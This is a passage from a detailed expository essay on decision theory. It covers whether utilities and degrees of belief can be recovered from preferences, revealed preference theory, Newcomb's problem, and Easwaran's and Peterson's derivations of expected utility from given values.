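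Describing the outcomes in more detail can make expected utility theory fit awkward choices. Suppose the woman values money in proportion to its amount, so that £50 is worth 0.50, but would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a sure £50. If that disappointment has a utility of −0.67, the gamble is worth 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−0.67) = 0.50, and she is indifferent, as she said. The same answer can therefore give two different values for £50 under expected utility theory, depending on how the outcomes are described.

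Buchak illustrates the danger with John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him, and prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences are circular unless staying at home to avoid the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome. That distinction seems fair, but if a theorist may draw any distinction, each outcome will occur in only one real choice, and no set of choices can conflict with the theory. The theorist can then fill in the comparisons Maurice never faces in many ways, which yield incompatible accounts of what he believes and wants. So observing more choices can distinguish between these decision theories only if the investigator limits what a person may care about.

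### Valuing money in Newcomb's problem

Decision theories that agree about risk can still lead us to infer different values from the same choice if they disagree about causation. Suppose a woman facing Newcomb's problem takes only the closed box, which may hold $1,000,000, and leaves the open box, which holds $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If she cares only about money, in proportion to its amount, her options score

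- closed box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An observer who takes her to reason evidentially therefore needs no other motive to explain her choice.

Causal decision theory treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, because nothing she does now can change them. Let q be her probability that the million is already there. Taking the closed box alone has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever q is. An observer who thinks she reasons causally must therefore explain her taking only the closed box by some further concern worth at least $1,000 to her, such as a dislike of seeming greedy. That observer might then advise her to turn down $900 for doing something else that looked equally greedy, while an observer who thought she reasoned evidentially would advise her to accept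 it.

The mismatch is much larger for someone who takes both boxes. Under causal decision theory, caring only about money can explain that choice. Under evidential decision theory, the person must also care about something else worth at least $979,000 to them, which is the difference between the expected payoffs of taking one box and taking both.

With a few more choices, an observer could distinguish between particular explanations of why the woman left the $1,000. If she reasons evidentially and cares only about money, she will leave anything up to $980,000 in the open box, but she will take both boxes if the predictor does no better than a coin toss. If she reasons causally and her dislike of seeming greedy is worth $5,000, she will leave the $1,000 even when the predictor is only guessing, but she will take both boxes as soon as the open one holds more than $5,000.

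But a defender of the causal reading can adjust the concern to fit. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, and the woman dislikes taking both boxes by an amount worth (2a − 1) × $1,000,000. This amount is $980,000 at 99% reliability and zero at 50%. A causal reasoner with this dislike makes exactly the same choices as the evidential reasoner, whatever the reliability and whatever the sum in the open box. The dislike is strange, which is a good reason to prefer the evidential reading, but her choices in these problems do not rule out the causal one.

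### Redrawing the line between belief and value

Some rivals to expected utility theory agree with it about every possible choice without redescribing outcomes. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences which fit expected utility theory also fit a different rule with different beliefs. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a numerical version. If a person maximises expected utility with probabilities p(E), we can instead credit her with degrees of belief b(E) = 9p(E) + 1, which run from 1 to 10, and a rule that adds up b(E) × u − u for each event E, where u is the utility of the outcome in that event. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, the total is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all options in the same order.

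In the £50 case, the woman's degree of belief that she will win the gamble becomes 7.3, and the gamble scores 7.3 × 1 − 1 = 6.3. The sure £50 scores 10u − u = 9u, so u(£50) is still 0.70. But her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability, because those for winning and losing, 7.3 and 3.7, add up to 11, while certainty is 10. So we cannot conclude from her preferences alone that her beliefs have the structure of probabilities.

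Philosophers disagree about whether the new beliefs are really different. Zynda proposed to treat as real only what all such descriptions share, which he thought was just the order in which a person ranks events by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that the order alone is not enough. You would easily choose between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. How much more likely you find one event than the other seems to explain the difference, and a ranking doesn't include that information.

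Elliott compares Zynda's rewriting to a change in how we write down lengths. We normally add the lengths of two rods to get their combined length, but we could describe the same rods on a scale where we multiply lengths instead, as long as we also rewrote the laws of physics that mention length. On his account, two theories describe the same psychology if their separate parts, such as beliefs and utilities, correspond one to one and jointly determine the same preferences. Zynda's example meets these conditions, so Elliott considers it a change of notation.

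Another of Elliott's examples fails the test, and it changes the values. It generalises the earlier case of the woman who might fall ill. Her bets fitted either an even chance of illness or a 1/3 chance with money worth twice as much to her when ill. In Elliott's version, an investigator can replace her probabilities with any others that don't assign zero to a state she considers possible. If the investigator then multiplies the utility of each prize in a state by the state's old probability divided by its new one, every bet keeps the same score.

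More choice data cannot settle this disagreement, because the two accounts predict the same choice for every bet on the woman's health, including bets nobody will ever offer. More data could separate the three readings of the £50 answer, which predict different choices in some cases. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate the limits of choice data with Sherlock Holmes, who suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences somehow stay the same. A representation theorem would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities. An investigator would need other evidence to detect the change, or an assumption about how beliefs and desires produce preferences.

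In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai discusses a more thorough way of redrawing the line, which he credits to Vladimir Nesov. If a probability function and a utility function can represent someone's preferences, so can two probability functions. On one account, the woman waiting to hear about a job considers an offer and a rejection equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Adding 2 to each desirability makes both positive. Multiplying them by the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 3/4 for the offer and 1/4 for the rejection. The probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4) are then enough to represent her preferences, because she prefers whatever has the higher ratio of the second probability to the first.

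The mathematics doesn't determine which set is her beliefs. Choosing 3/4 and 1/4 gives the rival account described earlier, in which she expects an offer and dreads rejection. Averaging the two sets of beliefs gives 5/8 and 3/8, which fit her preferences equally well when paired with desirabilities of 4/5 and −4/3.

One commenter on Dai's post replied that the choice of representation is not very interesting because it doesn't affect behaviour. Dai answered that it matters to any proposal to correct people's mistaken beliefs while respecting their values. Suppose an adviser learns that the woman's chances of an offer are even. The two accounts agree about all her preferences before the adviser steps in, but the correction affects them differently. If she already believed her chances were even, waiting for the result is still worth 0 to her. If she believed the chance was 3/4, and valued an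 offer at 2/3 and rejection at −2, the correction lowers the value of waiting to 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × (−2) = −2/3. If withdrawing her application was worth −1/2 to her on that account, the adviser would now tell her to withdraw.

Dai suggested tentatively that evolution may have favoured separating beliefs from values in such a way that people start from similar beliefs and differ mainly in their values. Someone who trusts you can then adopt your conclusions without hearing all the evidence behind them.

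## Does the problem vanish if utilities are defined by preferences?

Both accounts of the woman waiting to hear about a job fit all her preferences, yet they give her different beliefs and desires. This is a puzzle only for someone who thinks at most one of the accounts can be true. Many economists and some philosophers hold that utilities merely summarise a person's preferences, so any account that fits the preferences is correct. They reject the first step of the circularity objection, that a decision theory needs values as an input. Instead, they start with a person's preferences and use a representation theorem to derive utilities from them.

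### The case for a summary

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) traces the position to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists then widely thought that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to replace it with restrictions on choices. For example, if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second basket on a day when she could still afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that somewhat stronger restrictions have the same implications for demand as the theory that shoppers maximise a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. An economist can therefore write down a shopper's utilities without claiming anything about her feelings.

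Someone who defines utilities by preferences can still criticize a set of preferences. No assignment of utilities fits the usual preferences in Allais's lotteries, so a person who has those preferences and accepts the axioms must give up one of the preferences.

The theory can also extend known preferences to new choices. Suppose the woman who finds £50 as good as a 70% chance of £100 has to choose between two gambles:

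- **Three-way gamble:** a 20% chance of £100, a 60% chance of £50 and a 20% chance of nothing.
- **Simple gamble:** a 60% chance of £100, otherwise nothing.

She may not know which she prefers. But by independence, she can replace the £50 with a 70% chance of £100, which turns the three-way gamble into a 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 62% chance of £100. That is better than a 60% chance, so she should take the three-way gamble. This follows from her earlier answer and the axioms, without anyone having to find out how much she cares about money.

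Economists do this on a larger scale. In a passage that Beck quotes, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe fitting a utility function to the choices people make from some sets of options and using it to infer what those people would choose from the other sets.

### Choices or evaluations?

If everything starts from preferences, it matters what a preference is. The version of revealed preference theory that philosophers dispute holds that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Thoma (2021) defends this view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose from habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and psychologists disagree about how they do so. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory about choices alone covers all these cases without requiring an account of what causes the choices.

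Thoma also argues that a rival reading requires implausibly detailed mental states. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To make her preferences consistent, a theorist has to distinguish coffee on a day with a meeting from coffee on a day without one, and do the same for every other circumstance that might change her choice. She probably forms no attitude to anything so specific before choosing. Thoma thinks that ordinary desires, such as the desire for the taste of coffee, explain her behaviour. Decision theory helps only indirectly, by drawing attention to the features of her options that affect her choices.

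A common criticism is that choices do not reveal preferences unless we know what the person believes. In an example of Thoma's that Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. If we conclude that Sam prefers wasabi, we will probably mispredict what Sam does next. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that theorists have to consider beliefs when they describe a person's options, but maintains that preference can still be choice among the options described in this way. She proposes that the description should fit the person's beliefs and include any feature that would change the person's choice if they changed their mind about whether it was present.

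Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choice because that person cares about it, so Thoma's test relies on the information about motives that it was supposed to avoid. If Beck is right, an investigator needs to know something about a person's values before writing down the choices meant to yield the utilities. The case of Maurice and his holidays raised the same difficulty.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes the opposing view that preferences are total comparative evaluations. To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher after taking into account everything one considers relevant. Hausman argues that economists cannot do without preferences among outcomes that people have no power to choose between. A player in a game has to rank outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. A voter's preference about who wins explains her vote, even though no single voter decides the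 winner. On this view, preferences are real states that combine with beliefs to cause choices, so an investigator has to infer them and needs a rule for doing so. Hausman regards a complete and consistent ranking as an idealisation that no one achieves.

Critics of the behavioural reading add that if preferring tea is just choosing it, then "she chose tea because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. Vredenburgh argues that revealed preference theorists should explain by unification, bringing many facts under a few patterns.

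Beck shows what such a pattern can leave out. Suppose we have observed the coffee drinker only on days without important meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea summarises those observations perfectly, but it is wrong about the process behind them, because a meeting would make her choose tea. A revealed preference theorist can say that her preferences include the choices she would make on other days. But then the summary covers choices nobody has observed, and we need a reason beyond the observations to think it gets them right.

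### Explaining and correcting choices

People sometimes drive three miles further for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, even though the extra petrol costs more than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Meacham and Weisberg use these examples to show what happens when utility has to fit whatever people do. A theorist can still say that the drivers love a bargain so much that the trip maximises their expected utility. But utility is then just whatever remains of preference once belief is taken out, including every impulse and bias, and it becomes trivial to say that people maximise it or that they should. We would normally tell such a driver that she had made a mistake, because she wanted to save money and didn't. To criticise her in this way, we need an idea of what she wants that doesn't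 come from where she drives.

José Luis Bermúdez makes a similar complaint about new choices. Buchak reports that he thinks a theory of this kind can require people to make their preferences consistent but cannot restrict what they choose in a novel situation. The woman's two gambles look like a counterexample, since the theory recommended the three-way gamble, but it restricts her choice only if something requires her to stand by her old answer, and the axioms do not. Suppose she takes the simple gamble instead. An observer can say that she now finds £50 only as good as a 65% chance of £100. That makes the three-way gamble equivalent to a 20% + 0.6 × 65% = 59% chance of £100, so her choice is consistent.

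The philosopher Martin Peterson describes the problem from the decision maker's point of view. In his account, a woman he liked very much asked him to marry her. He said he needed time to think, and the next morning he borrowed every book on decision theory he could find in the university library. By late afternoon he had learned what the modern theory was about, but he still had no idea what to tell her.

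Peterson argues that the standard theory has its inputs and outputs the wrong way round. It starts from a complete ranking of uncertain prospects and derives probabilities and utilities from it. People can therefore use the theory only if they already know what to do, so it does not help them decide.

His own case shows how direct the circularity can be. Suppose he thought marrying now had a 60% chance of turning out well, and he preferred a good marriage to staying single and staying single to a bad marriage. In a standard gamble, he would say what chance of a good marriage would make marrying as attractive as staying single, and his answer would measure how much he valued staying single. To answer, he would have to know whether 60% was enough, which is what he had gone to the library to find out.

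### Represented as, or really so

Philosophers have often expected representation theorems to do more than summarise preferences. Meacham and Weisberg criticise the hope that the theorems show what degrees of belief and utilities are. They also criticise the hope that the theorems justify requiring degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and people to maximise expected utility.

Both hopes require inferring what a person is like from how we can represent them. Meacham and Weisberg compare this with representing a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk, which it isn't. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but he still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe, so the theorem represents him as wanting to protect her. One might object that no mind could be in such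 a state, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption about how beliefs and desires produce preferences, and they ask whether that assumption is an empirical claim.

If it is, they think the evidence either contradicts it or doesn't exist. The boldest version is that the theorem describes the beliefs and desires of actual people. But people violate independence in Allais's problem, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in experiments that some preferences reverse depending on whether subjects choose between bets or price them. Emotions interfere too. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk.

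A more cautious theorist could say that the description is only approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories, including Tversky and Kahneman's, are better approximations. The most cautious claim is only about what people would be like if their preferences obeyed the axioms. Nobody has evidence about such people, who might obey the axioms for many different reasons. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which we have no evidence for or against.

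The assumption could instead be treated as a definition, so that "utility" means the number the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg call this utility\* to distinguish it from the desires we normally talk about. Real people break the axioms and so have no utilities\*, which makes the notion useless for describing or advising them. Anyone who does have utilities\* already maximises their expectation. A defender could treat the theory as advice to acquire utilities\*. But any option maximises expected utility for some combination of beliefs and utilities, so this advice never determines which option a person should take.

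The attempt to justify the rules of rationality runs into the same dilemma. Suppose Jones pours an aged malt whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If his preferences as a whole could belong to some puritan who maximises expected utility, they satisfy every axiom. To criticise him, we have to say that he really wants the whisky, which his preferences alone do not show.

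David Christensen tried to close the gap by adding the norm that someone more confident of one proposition than another ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that any rescaling that keeps propositions in the same order, such as the earlier 9p + 1 version, satisfies this norm equally well, even if it breaks the laws of probability.

Meacham and Weisberg prefer a more modest approach. They would treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions that grew out of everyday talk about confidence and desire, and leave psychologists to find out how they behave and whether they exist at all. We could defend the norms of decision theory as we defend claims in ethics, by considering their advantages and drawbacks and checking them against our judgements about cases. On this approach, utility is independent enough of preference to explain a choice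 or show that it was a mistake. But investigators can also measure it wrongly, so they again need a sound theory for measuring it.

### Wedgwood's internal argument

Ralph Wedgwood accepts that rational choices maximise the expected value of something, but in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* he denies that this can be utility, if utility measures a person's preferences. He considers what preferences might be, and argues that on each reading a utility function either cannot measure them or is redundant.

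His first difficulty is that the theorems require too many preferences. They assume a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, which a finite human mind cannot form, and rationality can hardly require the impossible. The usual answer is that a rational person's preferences only have to be extendable to a complete, coherent ranking. There may be many ways to extend them, so the person gets a set of utility functions instead of one, and may choose any option that at least one function in the set ranks highest. Suppose the woman can say only that £50 is worth between 0.6 and 0.8. Her three-way gamble is then worth between 0.56 and 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the simple gamble, so the theory allows her to take either.

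Wedgwood argues that if "preference" means liking one thing more than another, even a rational person's preferences need not form a consistent ranking. Someone can enjoy a friend's company for his wit and dislike it for his callousness, without having any single attitude that combines the two.

If preferring is a kind of choosing, the ranking can depend on what else is available. Wedgwood adapts John Broome's example of a choice between a career in the army and one in the church. Suppose neither is better, so a rational person considers both eligible. Now add an army career that pays $500 more. It is clearly better than the ordinary army career but not clearly better than the church. With all three available, she rules out the ordinary army career and keeps the church. So she prefers the church to the ordinary army career here but not in the original situation, and no fixed utilities for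 the two careers can represent both facts. A theorist could treat the army career as a different prospect whenever a better-paid one is available. But the theorems require that the same outcome can appear in many different lotteries, which this redescription prevents.

This part of his argument is less decisive. A theorist could define preference only by choices between two options, and use a set of utility functions as before. Every function in the set would rank the better-paid army career above the ordinary one, and some would rank the church first. The ordinary army career would then be ineligible when all three were available, but eligible when the church was the only alternative. This defence works, but the theorist has to give up the idea that her preferences determine a single utility function.

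On the last reading, a preference is a judgement about which option is better. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to option A being better than option B by 1 unit of value, and a 40% chance to B being better by 20 units. She thinks A is probably better, but she would be sensible to choose B, whose expected advantage is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4 units. Preferences on this reading guide rational choice only if we identify them with expectations of goodness. Such preferences obey the axioms of coherence, but the person's beliefs about goodness already determine what she should choose, so utility as a measure of preference becomes redundant.

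Wedgwood concludes that rational choices maximise expected "choiceworthiness". He says this must be a special kind of goodness, made to fit a theory of rational choice, because with any familiar kind it seems reasonable to be cautious and take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 201 units or nothing. He leaves most of the explanation of what choiceworthiness is for later work. So his proposal restores values as an input, but we cannot say exactly which value to measure until we know more about the theory that will use it.

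Bermúdez considered a similar move, in which utility measures how good outcomes really are. In Buchak's summary, he thought this would let a theory assess new choices but not guide anyone, because people have access to the good only through their own beliefs about it.

### When word and deed disagree

A defender of the orthodox view can respond to these problems by not counting every choice as a preference. One suggestion is to count only considered preferences, where a person's choices and statements agree, but this leads to the regress that Bermúdez describes.

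Suppose a man says he would rather read in the evening than watch television, but watches television every evening. If he wants the theory to help him decide which preference to endorse, he needs a considered preference about that too. He may say he would rather endorse reading and do nothing about it. His words and actions then conflict again, and he has another question to settle. Bermúdez concludes that a theory restricted to considered preferences can neither guide people in such conflicts nor assess what they do.

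The regress can stop. If the man says he would rather be a reader and then gives his television away, he endorses the same preference in words and actions, which settles the original question. But the theory did not produce this agreement, and it cannot help people whose words and actions never agree.

A related reply is that a person needs only some reliable preferences, from which the theory can work out the rest. Peterson sees two weaknesses in this reply. The initial preferences may be too few to fill the gaps, and the theory gives no reason to keep them. The first weakness is more serious for some decisions than for others. Someone choosing an insurance policy might face dozens of possible losses, but each is easy to imagine, so they could answer simple questions about each and use the theory to calculate the rest. This may not work for someone considering a marriage proposal, who may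 have no settled view of the outcomes.

Even when the initial preferences are clear, extending them requires a rule. Suppose the woman always finds £50 as good as a 70% chance of £100. The table shows what each theory recommends based on that one answer, with the same weighting curve and risk function as before.

| Theory | Three-way gamble | Simple gamble | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.60 | Three-way |
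| Probability weighting, γ = 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Simple |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | 0.33 | 0.36 | Simple |

A defender of expected utility theory can answer that independence is a standard the woman accepts for her own preferences, not a guess about her psychology. If so, she has a good reason to take the three-way gamble. But if she understands the calculation and still prefers the simple gamble, she has to give up her original answer, her new preference, or independence, and expected utility theory does not determine which.

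She might keep the original answer because the question was simple and she has answered it the same way many times. This would be sensible if her answers were evidence of how much she values money. But someone who thinks that utility only summarises preferences cannot give that reason. On that view, her preferences are not evidence of anything further, so neither of the two conflicting preferences can be more accurate than the other.

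## Can a decision theory start from values taken as given?

The online discussion *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* reproduces a passage in which Peterson compares two ways of advising a forty-year-old woman who is thinking of divorcing her husband. An adviser who starts from preferences asks her to rank a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and then checks the ranking for consistency. An adviser who starts from values asks how good or bad each outcome would be for her and how likely it is, then uses her answers to work out whether she should leave. According to the 2012 handbook chapter *A philosophical assessment of decision theory*, classical decision theory started from values, and modern axiomatic theories such as Savage's reversed the order.

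Anyone who returns to the classical order must explain why a rational person should rank gambles by their average utility, since this is no longer true by definition. An old answer is that, in the long run, a person's average gain will probably be close to the expected gain. Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, rejects this answer because people make only finitely many choices, so maximising expected utility makes a better total likely but never certain. They would still need a reason to prefer a probably better total to, for example, a guarantee against the worst one. The lecture notes *Risk* describe a case where the long run counts against ranking gambles by their average monetary return. A startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment, so the average return is twice the stake. But an investor who puts everything she has into each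 of ten such startups in turn has only about one chance in ten million of avoiding bankruptcy.

### Dominance and rearranged prizes

Easwaran starts instead from dominance, a principle that few people dispute. As in Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the person already ranks the outcomes. One act dominates another if its outcome is better in every state, and she ought to prefer the dominant act. Dominance alone settles very little. For example, it doesn't rank a sure $20 against an act that pays $10 if a Democrat wins the presidency and $30 otherwise.

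Easwaran then adds cases in which a person ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C. Each new indifference therefore extends dominance to more pairs of acts.

One such indifference comes from rearranging outcomes among equally probable states. Suppose a woman is about to draw a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue. She prefers a weekend away to a dinner, a dinner to a book, and a book to nothing.

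| Act | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weekend | Dinner | Book |
| B | Book | Nothing | Dinner |
| B rearranged | Dinner | Book | Nothing |

A is better than B if the ball is red or white but worse if it is blue, so neither act dominates. The rearranged version of B offers the same prizes with the same chances as B, so she ought to be indifferent between the two. Since A is better than the rearranged version whichever ball she draws, she ought to prefer A to B. This conclusion depends only on the chances and how she ranks the prizes, not on how much better a weekend is than a dinner or on her choices between gambles.

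Rearranging is more controversial when a person cannot compare the prizes. In a puzzle from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a coin toss determines which of two boxes, one regular and one larger, holds a skiing trip and which holds a beach holiday. The larger box also contains $20. You are torn between the trips, and adding $20 to either would not settle it. If we swap the prizes in the regular box between heads and tails, the larger box is $20 better in both states, so Easwaran's method recommends it. But however the coin lands, you do not prefer the contents of the larger box to those of the regular box. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend choosing the larger box. Their opponents hold that you may decline to prefer it, since the regular box is certain not to leave you with a prize you like less. So even rearranging equally likely prizes relies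 on a disputed claim about rational choice.

### Keeping the chain consistent

Each added indifference could contradict a preference that the theory already requires. Easwaran calls a preference relation and an indifference relation compatible if a person is never required both to prefer one act to another and to be indifferent between them. Representation theorems assume consistent preferences, whereas Easwaran proves that the preferences his theory requires are consistent.

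He has to check all the relations together, because two indifference relations can each be compatible with a preference relation but contradict it when combined. To make this manageable, he uses relations that commute, meaning the order of the steps does not matter. Any long chain then reduces to one preference followed by one indifference. This works only if the theory covers a very rich set of acts, most of which nobody could ever perform. But the person does not need to have preferences about these acts, because the theory concerns what she ought to prefer if she considered them.

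The compatibility condition excludes some attractive principles. One of them extends dominance to acts that are better in some states and worse in none. Suppose a pointer can stop anywhere on a circle. Starting from a mark, we measure off points one radian apart in both directions without end, and no two of them coincide. An act yields n units at the nth point anticlockwise from the mark, loses n units at the nth point clockwise, and yields nothing elsewhere. If we turn the whole pattern of prizes clockwise by one radian, each of these points, including the mark, yields one unit more than before, and no other point changes. The extended principle therefore requires the agent to prefer the rotated act. But the rotation only moves prizes between equally probable places, so she should be indifferent. Easwaran keeps the indifference and applies dominance only when an act is better in every state.

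### Trading gains against losses

With rearrangement alone, the theory cannot compare a coin toss for 3 units of utility or nothing with a sure 1 unit. To compare them, Easwaran needs the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. He holds that a person should be indifferent to a change that makes an act better by some amount in one set of states and worse by the same amount in an equally probable set. The person should therefore be indifferent between the original toss and one with 1.5 units moved from heads to tails. The changed toss yields 1.5 units either way, which dominates the sure 1 unit, so the person should prefer the original toss to the sure unit too.

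Easwaran proves that trade-offs and dominance yield every strict preference that expected utility theory requires between acts on the same states, provided that outcomes are bounded above and below and probabilities can be divided finely enough. The proof transfers utility between states until each act has the same utility in every state, and this constant is the act's expected utility. For example, a 70% chance of £100 divides into ten equally likely cases, seven with utility 1 and three with utility 0. Transfers bring all ten to 0.7. The proof uses an approximation for acts whose utilities are not round numbers.

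Easwaran's theory also applies in some cases where expected utility theory gives no answer. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units if this takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Suppose the player can add a separate toss that gains 3 units on heads and loses 1 on tails. The expected utility is infinite with or without this toss, so expected utility theory cannot rank the two options. Easwaran's theory lets us move 1.5 units from heads to tails, which turns the extra toss into a gain of 1.5 or 0.5, so the player ought to add it. But the theory cannot rank the Pasadena game, whose expected utility depends on the order in which we add up the possible gains and losses, against any fixed amount.

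Differences in value don't have to be numbers on a single scale. Easwaran describes a person who would not give up a friend for any amount of money. This person violates the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the theorem doesn't give them a utility function. But the differences in value between outcomes still have an order, and the trade-off rule can use that order.

The theory leaves Newcomb's problem open because it does not determine which states of one act correspond to which states of another. If the million's presence in the box counts as the same state whether the agent takes one box or two, taking both dominates. Frederick Schick proposed matching the states in which the predictor is right with each other, and likewise those in which it is wrong. Neither act then dominates, and levelling the payoffs gives each act the score that evidential decision theory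 gives it.

### Does the trade-off rule assume the conclusion?

Peterson had already tried to derive expected utility from given probabilities and utilities. In outline, he uses four axioms:

1. An act whose outcomes all have the same utility has that utility itself.
2. An act is better than another if its outcome is better in every state and each state has the same probability under both acts.
3. We can redescribe any decision as one with equally probable states without changing the utilities of the acts.
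4. For any small loss in one of two equally probable outcomes, some gain in the other exactly makes up for it, and the same gain does so whatever the original utilities were.

One participant in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* thought the fourth axiom looked circular. It seems to let Peterson move utility between equally likely outcomes as long as the total stays the same, when he was supposed to be proving that only the total matters.

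Peterson uses the second axiom to prove that the gain must equal the loss, since the fourth axiom doesn't state this. Suppose a coin toss is worth 9 on heads and 4 on tails, and it takes a gain of 1.5 to make up for a loss of 1. Taking 1 from heads and adding 1.5 to tails gives 8 and 5.5. Then taking 1 from tails and adding 1.5 to heads gives 9.5 and 4.5. By the fourth axiom, this is exactly as good as the original toss, but it is better on both heads and tails, which contradicts the second axiom. If the gain were smaller than the loss, the result would be worse on both, so the two must be equal. The rest is then easy to derive. For example, a 25% chance of 11 and a 75% chance of 3 can be treated as four equally likely outcomes of 11, 3, 3 and 3. Moving 2 units from the best outcome to each of the others makes them all 5, so the gamble is worth 5, its expected utility.

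The derivation depends on the last clause of the fourth axiom, that the same gain always makes up for a given loss. The cautious person described earlier, who weights the better and worse outcomes of an even bet at 0.4 and 0.6, would reject it. If the outcome worth 9 loses 1 unit, she needs only two thirds of a unit more on the other. If the outcome worth 4 loses 1 unit, she needs an extra 1.5. She can accept the other three axioms and still not maximise expected utility. So the axiom does not simply restate the conclusion, but anyone whose caution makes them doubt expected utility theory has the same reason to doubt the axiom. In *Expected utility* (2008), Peterson analyses how the axiom relates to independence, the axiom that the usual preferences in Allais's problem violate.

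The axiom also excludes people whose utilities have an upper limit, because an outcome already at the limit cannot be improved. Easwaran likewise assumes that any outcome could be better by any given amount.

The lecture notes *Risk* derive expected utility from Jeffrey's formula for desirability. Choosing an act amounts to making it true that one of its possible outcomes occurs. Suppose, as the formula says, that the desirability of that proposition is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' desirabilities. If the states are also independent of the acts, an act's desirability is its expected utility, and maximising expected utility only means choosing what you desire most. But the assumption about averaging is now part of the theory of desire, and a cautious person can challenge it again there.

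Easwaran acknowledges that his trade-off rule conflicts with Buchak's theory, and he suspects that a modified rule would lead to her theory instead. If so, the same values could be supplied to either theory. Suppose we somehow know that £50 is worth 0.6 to a woman, on the same scale as before, and she is offered either £50 or a 70% chance of £100. Expected utility theory scores the gamble at 0.70 and recommends taking it. Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² scores it at 0.49 and recommends the £50, so knowing her values does not tell us which theory to use.

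### Utility as strength of desire

Theories that start from values need a kind of utility that does not come from preferences. The philosopher Paul Weirich has defended one in several books, including *Decision Space* (2001). He takes utilities to be degrees of desire, as probabilities are degrees of belief. Both are states of mind that help cause a person's choices, and the choices are evidence of them.

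Weirich denies that we must define a quantity by how we measure it. A thermometer reading is evidence of temperature and can be wrong. Similarly, someone whose preferences violate the axioms may still want one thing much more than another, although no representation theorem gives her a utility function. Strengths of desire can also explain and justify her choices.

Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, gives another reason to separate desire from preference. He discusses the view that we should maximise everyone's total desire satisfaction. On this view, adding a person to the population is good if that person's satisfaction is above zero and bad if it is below. Preferences leave the zero point of a utility scale arbitrary, so anyone who holds this view has to believe that desires contain something that preferences don't.

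*Desires and Preferences* (2007) raises a difficulty for treating desires as more basic than preferences. If preferring one thing to another is just desiring it more, nobody can have circular preferences, because three numbers can't each be larger than the next in a circle. Easwaran's approach avoids this result for preferences among acts, because the values determine what a person ought to prefer, and she may in fact prefer something else. Maurice's preferences about his holidays could then be mistaken, and we would not have to redescribe them until they made sense.

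A realist about utility can also separate how much someone values money from how she feels about risk, which the standard gamble mixes together. *Risk* points out that someone could love taking risks and still get less from each extra pound as she grew richer, while someone else could value every pound equally and avoid risks. Weirich allows people to dislike risk for its own sake, and counts having run a risk as part of a gamble's outcome. Suppose £50 is worth exactly half as much as £100 to the woman who asked for a 70% chance, and running the risk lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2 units whether she wins or loses. The gamble is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so she is indifferent, as she said. She would also be indifferent if £50 were worth 0.7 to her and she had no dislike of risk, but on Weirich's view there is a fact about which account of her is true.

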